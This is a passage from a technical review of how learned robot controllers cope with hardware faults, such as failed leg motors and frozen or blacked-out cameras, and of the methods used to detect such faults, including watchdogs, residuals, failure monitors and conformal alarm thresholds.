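To reduce this penalty, the actor has to infer from its readings what the critic receives directly.

A controller can infer that a motor is dead because the joint no longer moves as commanded. One reading is not enough to show this, since a knee that is 0.1 radian short of its target may be about to move. A second reading 20 milliseconds later shows whether it did. Gravina and colleagues tested one to seven readings and settled on three, although going from one to two helped by far the most.

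The policy also controls how often the robot steps. Small robots can often avoid falling by stepping quickly, but a heavy one may not have enough torque left for that. In simulation, after a front knee had failed, the policy made the robot step faster when it was on one leg and slower when it was on two. Under a comparison policy without this control, the robot made more irregular contact with the ground and jerked its healthy joints more.

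With a failed joint, the simulated robot climbed 10-centimetre steps and crossed ramps of up to 13 degrees. The real robot had no system for sensing the terrain and walked only on flat ground.

#### How much the inference adds

Injecting faults may not help much if the policy can't identify which joint is weak. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) trained a separate network to estimate how much strength each joint has left, from 1 for a healthy joint to 0 for a dead one. The network bases its estimates on the last ten readings and commands, and the policy receives them along with its normal inputs.

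They tested it in simulation on several bodies, including Cassie, a two-legged robot. Walking on flat ground with weakened joints, Cassie averaged 14.9 reward points with a policy trained without faults, 16.9 with one trained with faults but without the estimates, and 52.1 with one trained with both. For a robot arm that had to stack cubes, the corresponding success rates were 12.2%, 11.1% and 27.4%. The estimates clearly help, but the arm still failed nearly three times out of four, and reward points don't show how often Cassie fell.

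#### A separate expert for each fault

A four-legged robot normally trots, but if both hind legs fail, it has to drag itself along. A single network may struggle to learn such different movements. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), Turrisi, Pali and colleagues therefore trained one small network, or *expert*, for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg, and two failed hind legs. Another network infers the condition from recent readings and switches to the matching expert.

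On 8,192 simulated robots, the experts earned more reward than a single network under every fault, and the advantage was greatest with both hind legs disabled. Experts with layers of 32 units did about as well as a single network with layers of 128, which is useful for robots with little computing power. But each expert learns only from robots with its own fault, so covering more faults takes more simulation.

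The design also depends on switching to the right gait. If the detection network mistakes a failed leg for a healthy one, the robot uses a gait that relies on that leg. Turrisi and colleagues give no error rate for this network. They drove a real Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, over rocks with all its legs working, then across flat ground with both hind legs off, and then over the rocks on three legs. These tests show that the method can work outside simulation, but they don't show how reliably, because the number of attempts isn't reported.

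The controllers' reward rules change with the damage. A robot loses points when its trunk touches the ground, unless two of its legs have failed. The researchers decided in advance which standards a damaged robot may drop. A robot used near people would need similar decisions about speed, reach and load.

#### A damaged robot with an arm

An arm on a robot's back makes a leg fault more dangerous. The arm raises the centre of mass, and the robot has to lean to reach low or distant objects. If it leans over a weak leg, it can fall.

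*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this on a Go2 that carries an arm. One network uses recent readings to estimate which leg joint has failed, and in a test it found the right joint within about 0.05 seconds. Another takes the lean that the arm's policy requests and adjusts it for the fault. In one test, where the robot reached for a target near a front leg with a weakened lower joint, this adjustment cut that leg's share of the load from about 30% to 20%.

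In simulation, the robot stayed up with a dead motor in 80.8% of trials on average. That rate fell to 70.3% without the adjustment to its lean and to 52.5% without the fault estimate. With an existing controller not designed to handle faults, it was 29.4%.

Zhong and colleagues then ran 180 trials on the real robot, which had to pick an object up from the ground and place it on a table. In each cell below, the first number is how many times out of 20 the robot stayed up, and the second is how many times it placed the object.

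| Table height | Weakened motor | Dead motor | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

These are the most informative hardware results among the three 2026 studies of four-legged robots, because they include the failures. The robot fell in 16 of the 180 trials and stayed up but did not finish the task in another 25. Zhong and colleagues say that at the highest table it sometimes gave up reach to keep its balance, which is a sensible priority. Locked joints gave the worst results at every height, and the policy had trained only on weakened and dead motors. So a policy can cope with some faults it wasn't trained on, but less reliably. The physical trials did not compare the policy with another controller.

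### One policy for many bodies

Losing a leg effectively gives a robot a different body. Several groups have each trained one policy to control many bodies, which might prepare it for damage without anyone having to list the possible faults in advance.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), a paper from the company Skild AI, describes a policy trained on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy gets no exact description of its body and has to infer one from experience. Its memory can reach back about 18 seconds, whereas the policy of Gravina and colleagues uses three readings. In simulations of ten commercial and research robots that it hadn't been trained on, it covered 96% of the distance to its goal on average, compared with 99% for policies trained on each robot individually.

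On real hardware, the policy kept a robot walking on three legs after one knee locked, a fault it had not been trained on. When a robot's wheels locked, it began to walk instead. If a robot fell, it kept its memory of the fall and did better on the next attempt. This restores some of the flexibility of trial and error, but also its risk, because the robot may have to fall before it improves.

Other policies built to control many different bodies need a description of the robot. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) takes this description from the standard file that lists a robot's joints and links, and its policy controls robots with two, three or four legs. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained a policy on 50 legged robots and up to 10 million variations of them, and it then worked on real robots that were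 not used in training. After an accident, though, the description still matches the old body. Unless something detects the damage and corrects the description, the policy may be less prepared for a lost leg than its training suggests.

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) provides some direct evidence on lost limbs. It studies robots assembled from self-contained legs and describes a policy that learned from controllers for several different amputations. It reports that a real four-legged machine moved forward more with this policy than with the original controller in three new cases, including one in which only a single module remained.

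Learned controllers may have more trouble with humanoids than with four-legged robots. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a policy trained to control many different robot bodies transferred less well to a real humanoid than to the four-legged Go2. The researchers also tested the Go2 with its knees limited to a fifth of their normal range. They suggest that training may need a wider variety of humanoids.

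### What the experiments measure

The following table covers the six studies of damage recovery that bear most directly on whether a robot should carry on.

| Study | Damage tests on real hardware | Main measures | Measure of strain on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues | Yes, hundreds of runs | Walking speed, distance from target | None |
| Papaspyros and colleagues | No | Crawling speed, unsafe trials | Contact forces |
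| Kim | No | Speed, straightness, energy use, stability | None |
| Gravina and colleagues | Yes, on flat ground | Error in speed, time before a fall | Joint accelerations |
| Turrisi and colleagues | Yes, as a demonstration | Total reward | Only as part of the reward |
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes, 180 trials | Staying up, placing the object | Load on the faulty leg |

None of these studies measures the risk to bystanders or compares continuing to move with sitting or lying down. Kim's baseline robot, which doesn't search for a new gait, keeps walking with its old one. Kim's other robot stops searching early if the trials go badly, but it then walks for three more seconds with the best gait it has found.

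The usual measures do not capture safety. Survival time does not account for people the robot hits as it recovers its balance. Total reward combines speed, smoothness and balance into one number, so a robot could score well despite a few violent movements. Strain on the remaining joints also matters, because in a three-legged gait, three legs have to do the work of four. Most experiments are too short to show whether this extra load makes a second motor overheat.

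Some training rules favour movement after a fault. Gravina and colleagues reward a good standing posture only while the robot is healthy, so that this reward doesn't interfere with how the policy adapts. Turrisi and colleagues encourage the robot to keep its feet on the ground when commanded to stand still, whatever the fault. Their rule is better suited to a robot that may have to stop, though they don't report how well their robot stops.

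The same methods could teach a robot to stop safely. After each injected fault, a training program could command the robot to sit down within three seconds and reward it for doing so gently and without leaving a marked area. Researchers could then count how often it succeeded with each faulty joint, and compare that with how often it fell when it kept walking. This looks achievable with existing tools for four-legged robots, since sitting down on three legs is probably no harder than climbing steps on three legs.

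It is much less clear whether a learned controller could keep the warehouse robot moving. A search that takes a minute is too slow to help in mid-stride. Estimating the fault within 0.05 seconds would leave most of the 1.25-second fall to respond, but a two-legged robot with a dead knee has only one good leg to respond with. Cassie's results suggest that a two-legged robot can make better use of weakened joints, but they come from simulation and don't show whether it could reach the ground under control.

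## What do robots do when a camera goes dark or freezes?

How a robot responds to a camera fault depends on how its policy handles missing or outdated images. Most of the evidence comes from robot arms run by vision-language-action models. These arms usually have a scene camera, which shows the whole work area from a distance, and a wrist camera, which moves with the gripper and gives a close-up view.

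### Losing one camera of two

Suh and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T, on three sets of simulated tabletop tasks. They trained each model once with proprioception and once without, because some models in use don't have it. In each trial they blacked out or froze one camera and left the other working. The table gives success rates for the versions with proprioception in trials where the fault was present from the start. Each figure covers 450 trials.

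| Fault | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Robots did worse when a camera froze than when it went black, and worse when they lost the wrist camera than when they lost the scene camera. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar pattern with black images. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when only the scene view was black, but almost never when both views were.

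The wrist camera matters so much because the models depend on it to locate objects. When Suh and colleagues removed only the objects on the table from the simulated wrist image, the success rate fell to 2.7% or less, even though the scene camera still showed every object. Two cameras with different views therefore lack the redundancy of a two-channel safety circuit, because neither can replace the other.

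### Different dangers behind similar failure rates

On one of the three task sets, Suh and colleagues also recorded what the arm did physically. They counted contact with objects other than the target, and trials in which such an object moved more than 2 centimetres. They also counted trials in which the contact force stayed above 100 newtons (roughly the weight of 10 kilograms) for a quarter of a second, and trials in which a joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit. These are the results for π0.5 with a wrist-camera fault from the start:

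| Measure | No fault | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Time in contact with other objects | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Trials that disturbed another object | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Trials with sustained high force | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Trials with excessive joint speed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

The arm usually failed without doing much harm when the camera image went black. When the image froze, it disturbed other objects eight times as often, and more than a third of trials involved sustained high force. The force measure doesn't identify what was being pressed, and it includes the robot pressing against itself. Frozen trials lasted longer because none ended early in success, but nearly four in five blackout trials failed too, so this can explain only a small part of the difference. The arm's movement commands were about the same size on average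 under both faults, so it wasn't moving more forcefully in general.

GR00T succeeded in 8.0% of trials with a black wrist image and in none with a frozen one. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of the blackout trials and 82.0% of the frozen ones, a difference that the success rates alone give no reason to expect.

A robot can drop objects more often when its wrist camera goes dark than when it freezes. When the camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of trials under blackout and 2.0% under freezing, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Without proprioception, the rates were 28.7% and 6.7%, and for GR00T they were 42.7% and 6.7%. A policy with neither a wrist image nor a reading of its finger positions has little information about whether it is holding anything. Suh and colleagues also found that blackout made the models switch more often between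 opening and closing the gripper.

### Why an old image misleads

After a camera freezes, the robot's commands deviate further from normal as the image becomes more outdated. If the wrist camera freezes with a mug 20 centimetres in front of the gripper, the policy may keep moving the gripper forward until it hits the mug.

Suh and colleagues measured this drift by comparing the direction of each command with that of the command at the same moment in a trial without a fault. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. During the first second of a wrist freeze, the typical value was 0.99 or 1.00. Between two and a half and four seconds, it was between −0.10 and 0.07, so the commands' direction had almost no relation to normal. During a wrist blackout, it was still about 0.75 over the same period. Part of the drift is expected, because by then the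 arm is in a different place and may need different commands.

Proprioception helped much more with black images than with frozen ones. On the same task set, it raised π0.5's success from zero to 21.3% when the wrist camera went black, but success stayed close to zero with or without it when the wrist image froze. With the frozen image, the robot disturbed other objects slightly more often with proprioception (42.7% of trials) than without it (37.3%). This may be because accurate joint readings can make up for a missing image but conflict with a frozen one that appears valid.

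Because the drift starts slowly, the arm is still moving sensibly in the first second after a freeze. That is a good time to stop it, but also when the fault is hardest to detect from its movements.

### The same faults on a real arm

In the real-arm trials, Suh and colleagues had π0.5 use a small arm called the WidowX to put a block into a bowl. With both cameras working, the arm succeeded all ten times without unintended contact. With the scene camera black, it succeeded nine times in ten, but two of those successes involved unintended contact. It succeeded five times with the scene camera frozen and never with the wrist camera black or frozen.

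Proprioception again had an effect that the success rate does not measure. With the wrist camera black, the arm failed all ten trials whether or not it had proprioception. But with proprioception its joints typically stayed at least 0.167 radian (almost ten degrees) from the end of their permitted range, while without it they came within 0.007 radian (less than half a degree).

In simulation, a frozen camera pushed the arm's joints closer to their limits, but it did not do so consistently on the real arm. The real arm's ordinary control software capped the size of each movement and kept the joints within set bounds, which may have prevented some of the wilder behaviour. The real trials support the general pattern, but ten per condition is too few to give precise rates.

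### Training with missing cameras

The most direct remedy is to train the policy with some camera images missing. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with the scene image blacked out in 20% of its training samples. Success rose from 22% to 94% when the scene camera went dark, and from 2.7% to 53% when it froze, a failure the training did not include. Doing the same for the wrist camera raised success from about 21% to 73% when that camera went dark and from zero to 30% when it froze.

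These gains apply only to the camera that was blacked out in training. Training with a black scene image did not help when the wrist camera failed. After the researchers split the blacked-out samples between the two cameras, the policy performed well if either one went dark, but its success rate fell to about 13% when the scene camera froze and 9% when the wrist camera froze.

A policy that is told an image is old still has to learn how to respond, and the warning helped little in a smaller test of π0.5 without proprioception. Training on some outdated images gave 2% success when the wrist camera froze. Adding a signal that marked which images were outdated raised this to 10%, a difference of four trials in 50 that could be chance.

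Some methods, such as *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), train models to produce the same action for a clean image and a disturbed one. This is reasonable for the disturbances in that paper, which include blur, dead pixels and small shifts, because the robot can still make out the scene. It would be a poor rule for a dead camera, since a robot that can't see its gripper may need to slow down or stop.

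### Filling in the missing view

Most experiments so far involve a camera that never worked during the task. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, cut cameras off partway through. Their benchmark, MAIL-Bench, has 900 fixed scenes, 50 for each of 18 simulated kitchen tasks. A policy first attempts every scene with all its cameras working. It then repeats each scene it solved from the same starting position, but permanently loses the wrist camera, the third-person cameras (which have a wider view) or all of them. The loss comes after 30, 45 or 60% of the time the policy needed on its first attempt, which gives nine kinds of interruption.

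The score for each task is:

task score = (share of scenes solved with all cameras + sum of nine retained shares) / 10

A retained share is the fraction of previously solved scenes that the policy still solves after one kind of interruption. The overall score is the average over the 18 tasks.

Jiang and colleagues also developed a remedy called MINT, which has two parts. In the first, the policy trains on examples, 40% of which have some or all cameras missing. A flag marks each missing camera, and the network ignores whatever is in that image slot. In a freeze, by contrast, the old image keeps influencing the commands.

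The second part replaces the missing image with a predicted one. For the wrist camera, or when all cameras are off, the software shifts the last real image along its most recent direction of motion. For the third-person cameras, it uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after the robot's latest commands. The world model also predicts the wrist view, which the software can compare with the real image because the wrist camera still works in this case. If the two differ too much, the software treats the other predictions as wrong too.

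MINT stops using a predicted view as soon as it fails a check and doesn't restore it during that attempt. World-model predictions also end after 64 control steps, or 3.2 seconds. Checks on the simpler wrist predictions begin only after 64 steps, so the robot can act on an unchecked view until then. These predictions have no time limit, but they end once the gripper has moved too far from where it was when the last real image was taken.

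The table shows part of the results. The interruption columns give retained shares.

| Policy | Solved with all cameras | Wrist off at 30% | Third-person off at 30% | All off at 30% | All off at 60% | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 40.2% | 16.5% | 34.0% | 3.8% | 17.6% | 0.257 |
| π0.5 with MINT | 46.3% | 15.6% | 49.7% | 11.6% | 28.6% | 0.349 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 45.0% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 0.246 |
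| GR00T N1.5 with MINT | 54.4% | 45.7% | 50.4% | 14.7% | 36.9% | 0.462 |

MINT helped GR00T with every kind of interruption, but it did not help π0.5 when the wrist camera failed early. Most of GR00T's improvement came from training, since the trained policy scored 0.438 without predicted images and only 0.024 higher with them. The predictions helped most when the third-person cameras failed early, raising the retained share from 40.5% to 50.4%. Some of the underlying numbers are small. Every task counts equally, including closing a toaster oven, which the original π0.5 did in only two of 50 scenes.

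Jiang and colleagues then tested MINT on a real robot, the AgiBot G2, with four tabletop tasks and ten trials of each task in each condition. MINT did better than the original model whenever a camera was missing and no worse when all the cameras worked.

### Short gaps in vision

A camera can also fail for a moment and recover. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a real two-armed robot that has three cameras and also senses the currents in its motors. The robot plans in *chunks*, short batches of commands that it carries out before it looks again. The researchers gave each chunk a 10% chance of being planned without any images, so a task of 30 chunks had about a 96% chance of including at least one blind chunk.

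An ordinary policy attempted six tasks, including closing a zipper and pulling out a plug, five times each. It succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with working cameras but only 2 of 30 with gaps in the camera feed.

Their remedy, *targeted modality dropout*, removes whichever kind of input the policy relies on most during training. The kinds are images, motor currents and the written instruction. The training program estimates reliance from the network's attention weights, which show how much each input contributes to its internal calculations. At the height of training, it removes the leading input from up to 60% of samples. It also rewards an even balance:

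total loss = usual training loss − 0.001 × entropy of the three shares

Entropy is highest when the three shares are equal. A policy trained this way succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with the gaps and 15 of 30 without them. A version that removed inputs at random and had no reward for balance succeeded in only 4 of 30 attempts with working cameras.

With the gaps, the new policy pulled out the plug five times instead of three but did worse at two other tasks, so its total stayed the same. Losing vision is unlikely to make unplugging easier, so chance probably plays a large part in results from five attempts. Even with working cameras, the new policy never closed the zipper, while the ordinary policy closed it three times out of five. Relying less on vision may have made the new policy worse at precise grasping.

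It is also unclear whether balanced attention made the policy robust. Suh and colleagues adjusted π0.5's attention to match that of a version trained with blackouts. Its success rate under scene blackout rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%, while the trained version reached 94.7%. The models differ, but this suggests that training with blackouts changes more than how a model divides its attention among inputs.

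During the gaps, Shikada and colleagues saw the robot's hands make sudden, jump-like movements. The ordinary policy's commands changed 3.12 times as much from one step to the next when a blind chunk took over as when a normal chunk did, compared with 2.29 times for the new policy. The new policy made the jumps smaller, but they could still startle or hit someone working beside the robot, and a count of completed tasks does not include them.

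### When a remedy adds risk

Suh and colleagues measured physical effects after applying their remedies, and some results got worse as others improved. When they trained π0.5 without proprioception to cope with a black wrist image, its success rate under that fault rose from zero to 56%, but the share of time it spent in contact with other objects rose from 0.4% to 3.5%. Some increase is expected, because a robot that gets more done will also touch more things, but 3.5% is higher than the 2.3% for the original policy with working cameras.

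The same training had a worse result when the wrist image froze. The joints exceeded their speed limits less often, but contact with other objects rose from 5.9% to 10.0% of the time, and none of the 150 trials succeeded.

Suh and colleagues also tried replacing the network's internal representation of the faulty image with the average representation of normal images from the same camera, which requires no retraining. Under scene blackout, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of trials in which it disturbed another object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that a black image makes the policy move less, which prevents some accidents. The network may process the average representation as it would a normal image, so the arm moves more even though the policy has no more information.

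The timing of the blackout matters here too. When the wrist camera went dark around the moment of grasping, the replacement lowered successes from 115 to 76 out of 150. A remedy tested on one camera at the start of a task may not help with another camera halfway through.

### What success scores reward

Most of these experiments judge a policy mainly by whether it finishes the task, so a policy that detects a dead camera and halts safely gets the same mark as one that knocks objects off the table. On MAIL-Bench, GR00T with MINT solves 54.4% of scenes when all cameras are available and scores 0.462 overall. If it halted safely after every interruption, it would retain none of that success in any of the nine conditions, and its overall score would fall to 0.054.

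The benchmark also gives full credit to a robot that finishes a task without sight. When all cameras were turned off 60% of the way through the task, GR00T with MINT still opened the head of a stand mixer in all 34 scenes it had solved before. The remaining movement was predictable enough to finish from joint readings and memory. But the simulated kitchen had nobody in it, and in a real one the robot could not have seen a hand reaching into the bowl.

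A success score can be misleading even when every sensor works. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to existing simulated tasks, with limits on contact force, how far the arm may push other objects, and how far it may tilt what it carries. Fifteen tabletop policies had success rates above 90%, but each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of trials. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one limit. Some limits are strict, since moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation. The study therefore also measures how badly a policy breaks a limit, so that a slight excess of force doesn't count the same as a heavy blow.

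A better scoring system would at least distinguish between kinds of failure. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts each trial into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. Of the four models it compared in full, the best failed unsafely in 15% of trials and the worst in 37%. A larger share of the weaker models' failures was unsafe, so they were not more cautious. In tests with degraded images, the measured risk rose before success collapsed, so a falling success rate may be a late warning. But a safe failure doesn't show that the robot chose to stop, because the category covers any failed trial without a violation, including one in which the arm moves around in empty space until time runs out.

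### Whether the robot could have stopped

The robots in the studies by Suh, Jiang, Shikada and their colleagues had no option to stop when a camera failed. When MINT withdraws a predicted view, the policy continues with the remaining inputs, even if none are images. The lack of a stop option is striking because these robots are arms on stable bases, which can hold still far more easily than a walking humanoid can.

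*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can stop a robot arm when its cameras freeze. The software checks whether the images, joint readings and commands are consistent with each other. If the images are only late, it tries to correct for the delay and lets the task continue. If they stay frozen, it sets the arm's movement to zero and leaves the gripper as it was. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested the software on π0, an earlier model in the same family, by freezing both cameras in 2,000 simulated trials.

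| Outcome with both cameras frozen | π0 alone | π0 with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 3.05% | 0% |
| Timely safe failure | 0% | 100% |
| Unprotected failure | 96.95% | 0% |

The protected robot succeeded slightly less often than the unprotected one, but it carried out only two more small commands after the software detected the freeze. A version without the stop carried out an average of 259.

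The perfect score depends partly on how Yu and colleagues defined an unprotected failure. They also tested a simple rule that paused the arm when images looked old. The rule paused the arm at 96.55% of decision points, but they counted all its trials as unprotected failures because it never ended the task in a final safe state. Their own stop only suppresses movement and does not guarantee that the arm avoids a collision. It is also ordinary software, so it could not replace a protective stop that meets a performance level.

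Stopping the arm can leave a task at an awkward point, such as when the arm is holding a pan over a stove. *SafeLoop* (2026) argues that long tasks "cannot rely on stop-only rules". Its software tries to predict a hazard, move the arm back to a safe configuration and then continue the task. After a camera fault, an arm could in principle retrace its last few seconds using joint readings alone. But without a working camera, it couldn't detect whether someone had reached into the space it just left.

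Adding "stop if a camera fails" to a robot's written instructions may not make it stop, because models sometimes ignore their instructions. Fei and colleagues found that one model did about as well on one set of tasks with no instruction at all. When they named a different object as the target, models still tended to go for the original one. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that a single sentence in the prompt does not make a policy hold still by default, even when it has no task. The command to stop therefore has to come from outside the policy, or from training aimed at stopping.

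None of the camera-fault experiments let the robot ask a person for help, even though an operator watched the arm in the WidowX trials and manually ended some failed attempts.

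## Can a robot tell that it is impaired?

A rule such as "stop if a camera fails" works only if something detects the failure in time. A robot arm at rest may have minutes, while a two-legged robot in mid-stride has a fraction of a second. The simplest checks need no machine learning and catch some faults that more elaborate monitors may miss.

### Timestamps, counters and watchdogs

A camera can label every image with its capture time and a counter that goes up by one each time. The receiving software subtracts the capture time from the current time to get the image's age. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so if the newest image is 100 milliseconds old, about three have failed to arrive. A repeated counter value means the software has received the same image again, and a skipped value means images have gone missing.

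These checks can expose a freeze within about a tenth of a second, while the robot's commands are still close to normal.

A *watchdog timer* does a similar job for software. It counts down from, say, 50 milliseconds, and a working program resets it every cycle. If the program hangs, the timer reaches zero and triggers a preset response. For a policy that runs fifty times a second, a 50-millisecond timer runs out after two missed cycles.

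Both methods check whether data arrives on time, not whether it is correct. If a camera's electronics put new timestamps on an old picture, the picture's age and counter look normal. The software can look for this fault by comparing successive pictures. Electronic noise makes two pictures of a motionless scene differ slightly, so several identical pictures in a row suggest a freeze, unless compression has removed the noise. The software can also compare the pictures with the robot's movement. If the joint sensors show that the wrist has moved ten centimetres but the wrist camera's picture hasn't changed, either the joint sensors or the camera is wrong.

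### Residuals

A *residual* is the gap between what a model predicts and what a sensor measures. Suppose a robot arm starts to raise its 2 kg forearm from a level position. The forearm's centre of mass is 0.2 metres from the elbow, so gravity accounts for 2 × 9.81 × 0.2, or 3.9 newton-metres of torque. If accelerating the forearm takes another 0.5 and overcoming friction takes 0.4, the model predicts:

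torque = 3.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 4.8 newton-metres

The current in the elbow motor indicates that the motor is supplying 7.8, which leaves a residual of 3.0. If the residual stayed below 1.0 when the arm was healthy, something has changed.

The residual alone doesn't identify the cause. A worn gearbox, a heavier object in the gripper or a person leaning on the forearm could all produce the extra torque. The way the residual changes over time helps to distinguish them. Friction reverses when the joint changes direction, while extra weight always pulls downwards and adds the most torque when the forearm is level. A person's push often starts suddenly and follows neither pattern.

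Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a rougher measure that needs no model of the arm. They divide the distance the gripper has moved by the average size of the recent movement commands. A low value means that the gripper is barely moving despite commands to move, as in a jam, but the value could also be low when a healthy arm pushes a plug into a socket. An arm can also move smoothly towards the wrong place, so a second score compares its movement with 50 successful runs at the same stage of the task. They tested both scores in simulation, on failing tasks rather than broken hardware.

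Severe damage can undermine the model that makes the prediction. Software that estimates a legged robot's motion often relies on assumptions about which parts touch the ground. Turrisi and colleagues point out that a robot dragging its body breaks these assumptions, so the estimates can get worse just when the robot most needs them. They use trained networks instead, but their fault-detection network chooses from a fixed list of faults. If a bent shin isn't on the list, the network would have to classify it as a different fault or as no fault. Training such a network also takes examples labelled with the right fault, and *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes that the data a robot collects outdoors has no such labels.

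### When two sensors disagree

If three sensors measure a robot's knee angle as 0.50, 0.51 and 0.62 radians, the controller can use the middle value and flag the third sensor. The sensors can be of different kinds. For example, a position sensor on the motor also gives the knee angle once the software accounts for the gears.

With only the readings 0.50 and 0.62, the controller can detect that one is wrong but not which. Averaging them gives 0.56, which is wrong whichever reading is correct. The difference matters because it would change the torque by 36 newton-metres in the walking controller of Gravina and colleagues.

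Past readings sometimes show which sensor is faulty. A knee can't turn 0.12 radian in a thousandth of a second, so a sensor whose reading jumped that far in that time is probably the faulty one. A check like this might have flagged the sensor that failed suddenly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, but not the one on the Lion Air aircraft, which had been wrong since it was installed. A small test movement can expose a stuck sensor, but not one with a constant error, because its reading changes by the same amount as a working sensor's.

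If a robot can't resolve a disagreement between its sensors, it needs an action that is acceptable whichever reading is right. Adding sensors makes unresolved disagreements less common, but a majority of the sensors can be wrong at the same time, as when ice blocked airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447.

### Monitors for learned policies

A policy can fail even when every sensor and motor works, for example by choosing a poor grasp. Researchers have therefore built runtime monitors that detect when a task is failing, whatever the cause. These monitors may detect a hardware fault through its effects, but few of their tests involve one.

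*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model, the numbers in its last layer before it produces a movement. When the model is failing, these features tend to fall in the same region even for different tasks. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns them into a failure score and adds less than a millisecond to each decision. On simulated tasks not used to train the detector, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 77 or 78% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 50% for guessing.

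Collecting examples of robot failures is expensive and sometimes dangerous. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, which trains only on successes and flags anything that looks different. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it leaves unflagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Those figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever of several scoring methods worked best in each setting. In one simulated test, a camera shifted ten centimetres upwards in the middle of a task, which is similar to a hardware fault.

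Other monitors check whether a policy's plans are consistent. Many policies plan a sequence of actions but carry out only the first part before planning again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the plans repeatedly differ where they overlap, the policy is probably failing. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines this check with a measure of how far the policy's internal features are from those in the training data, and raises an alarm if either the inconsistency or the distance is too high. This adds one to three milliseconds to each decision. STAC, an older method, samples many plans at every step and measures how their distribution changes between steps. When Xu and colleagues ran it with 256 plans, it took 1.45 seconds per step, longer than the warehouse robot took to fall.

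Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a policy that fails consistently, such as one that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. A frozen camera might cause such a failure, since the old image looks familiar and successive plans based on it may agree. A frame counter would easily detect that the camera had frozen.

#### How late the alarms come

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate from a policy's internal features how much of the task remains, then compare that with a typical successful run:

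score = estimated share remaining − (1 − elapsed time / typical duration)

If a task usually takes 20 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 15. If the monitor estimates that 70% remains, the score is the difference, 0.45, which means the robot is well behind. The monitor trains only on successful attempts.

The table compares it with the two versions of SAFE on simulated tasks. All three are set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. "Halfway" means half of the run's full length.

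| Monitor | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 60% of the way through |
| SAFE, judging each moment separately | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier moments | 37% | 72% | 53% |

All three miss at least a fifth of failures, and even the fastest detects little more than a third by the halfway point. That may be soon enough to spare an arm minutes of useless effort, but a fall must be detected within tenths of a second. Performance also varies with the task. On a real arm, the progress probe distinguished failing from successful moments fairly well on average, but did worse than chance when the arm poured coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the policy's internal features much.

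### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before an alarm sounds. *Conformal prediction* sets this threshold from past successes. In its simplest form, the engineer records the highest score from each of n successful runs, sorts these from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position:

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the acceptable share of false alarms. With 99 runs and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among them, and five of those are above the threshold. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however the scores are distributed.

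SAFE and FAIL-Detect vary the threshold during the task, because a score that is normal at the start may be a sign of failure near the end. A successful run's score should stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α.

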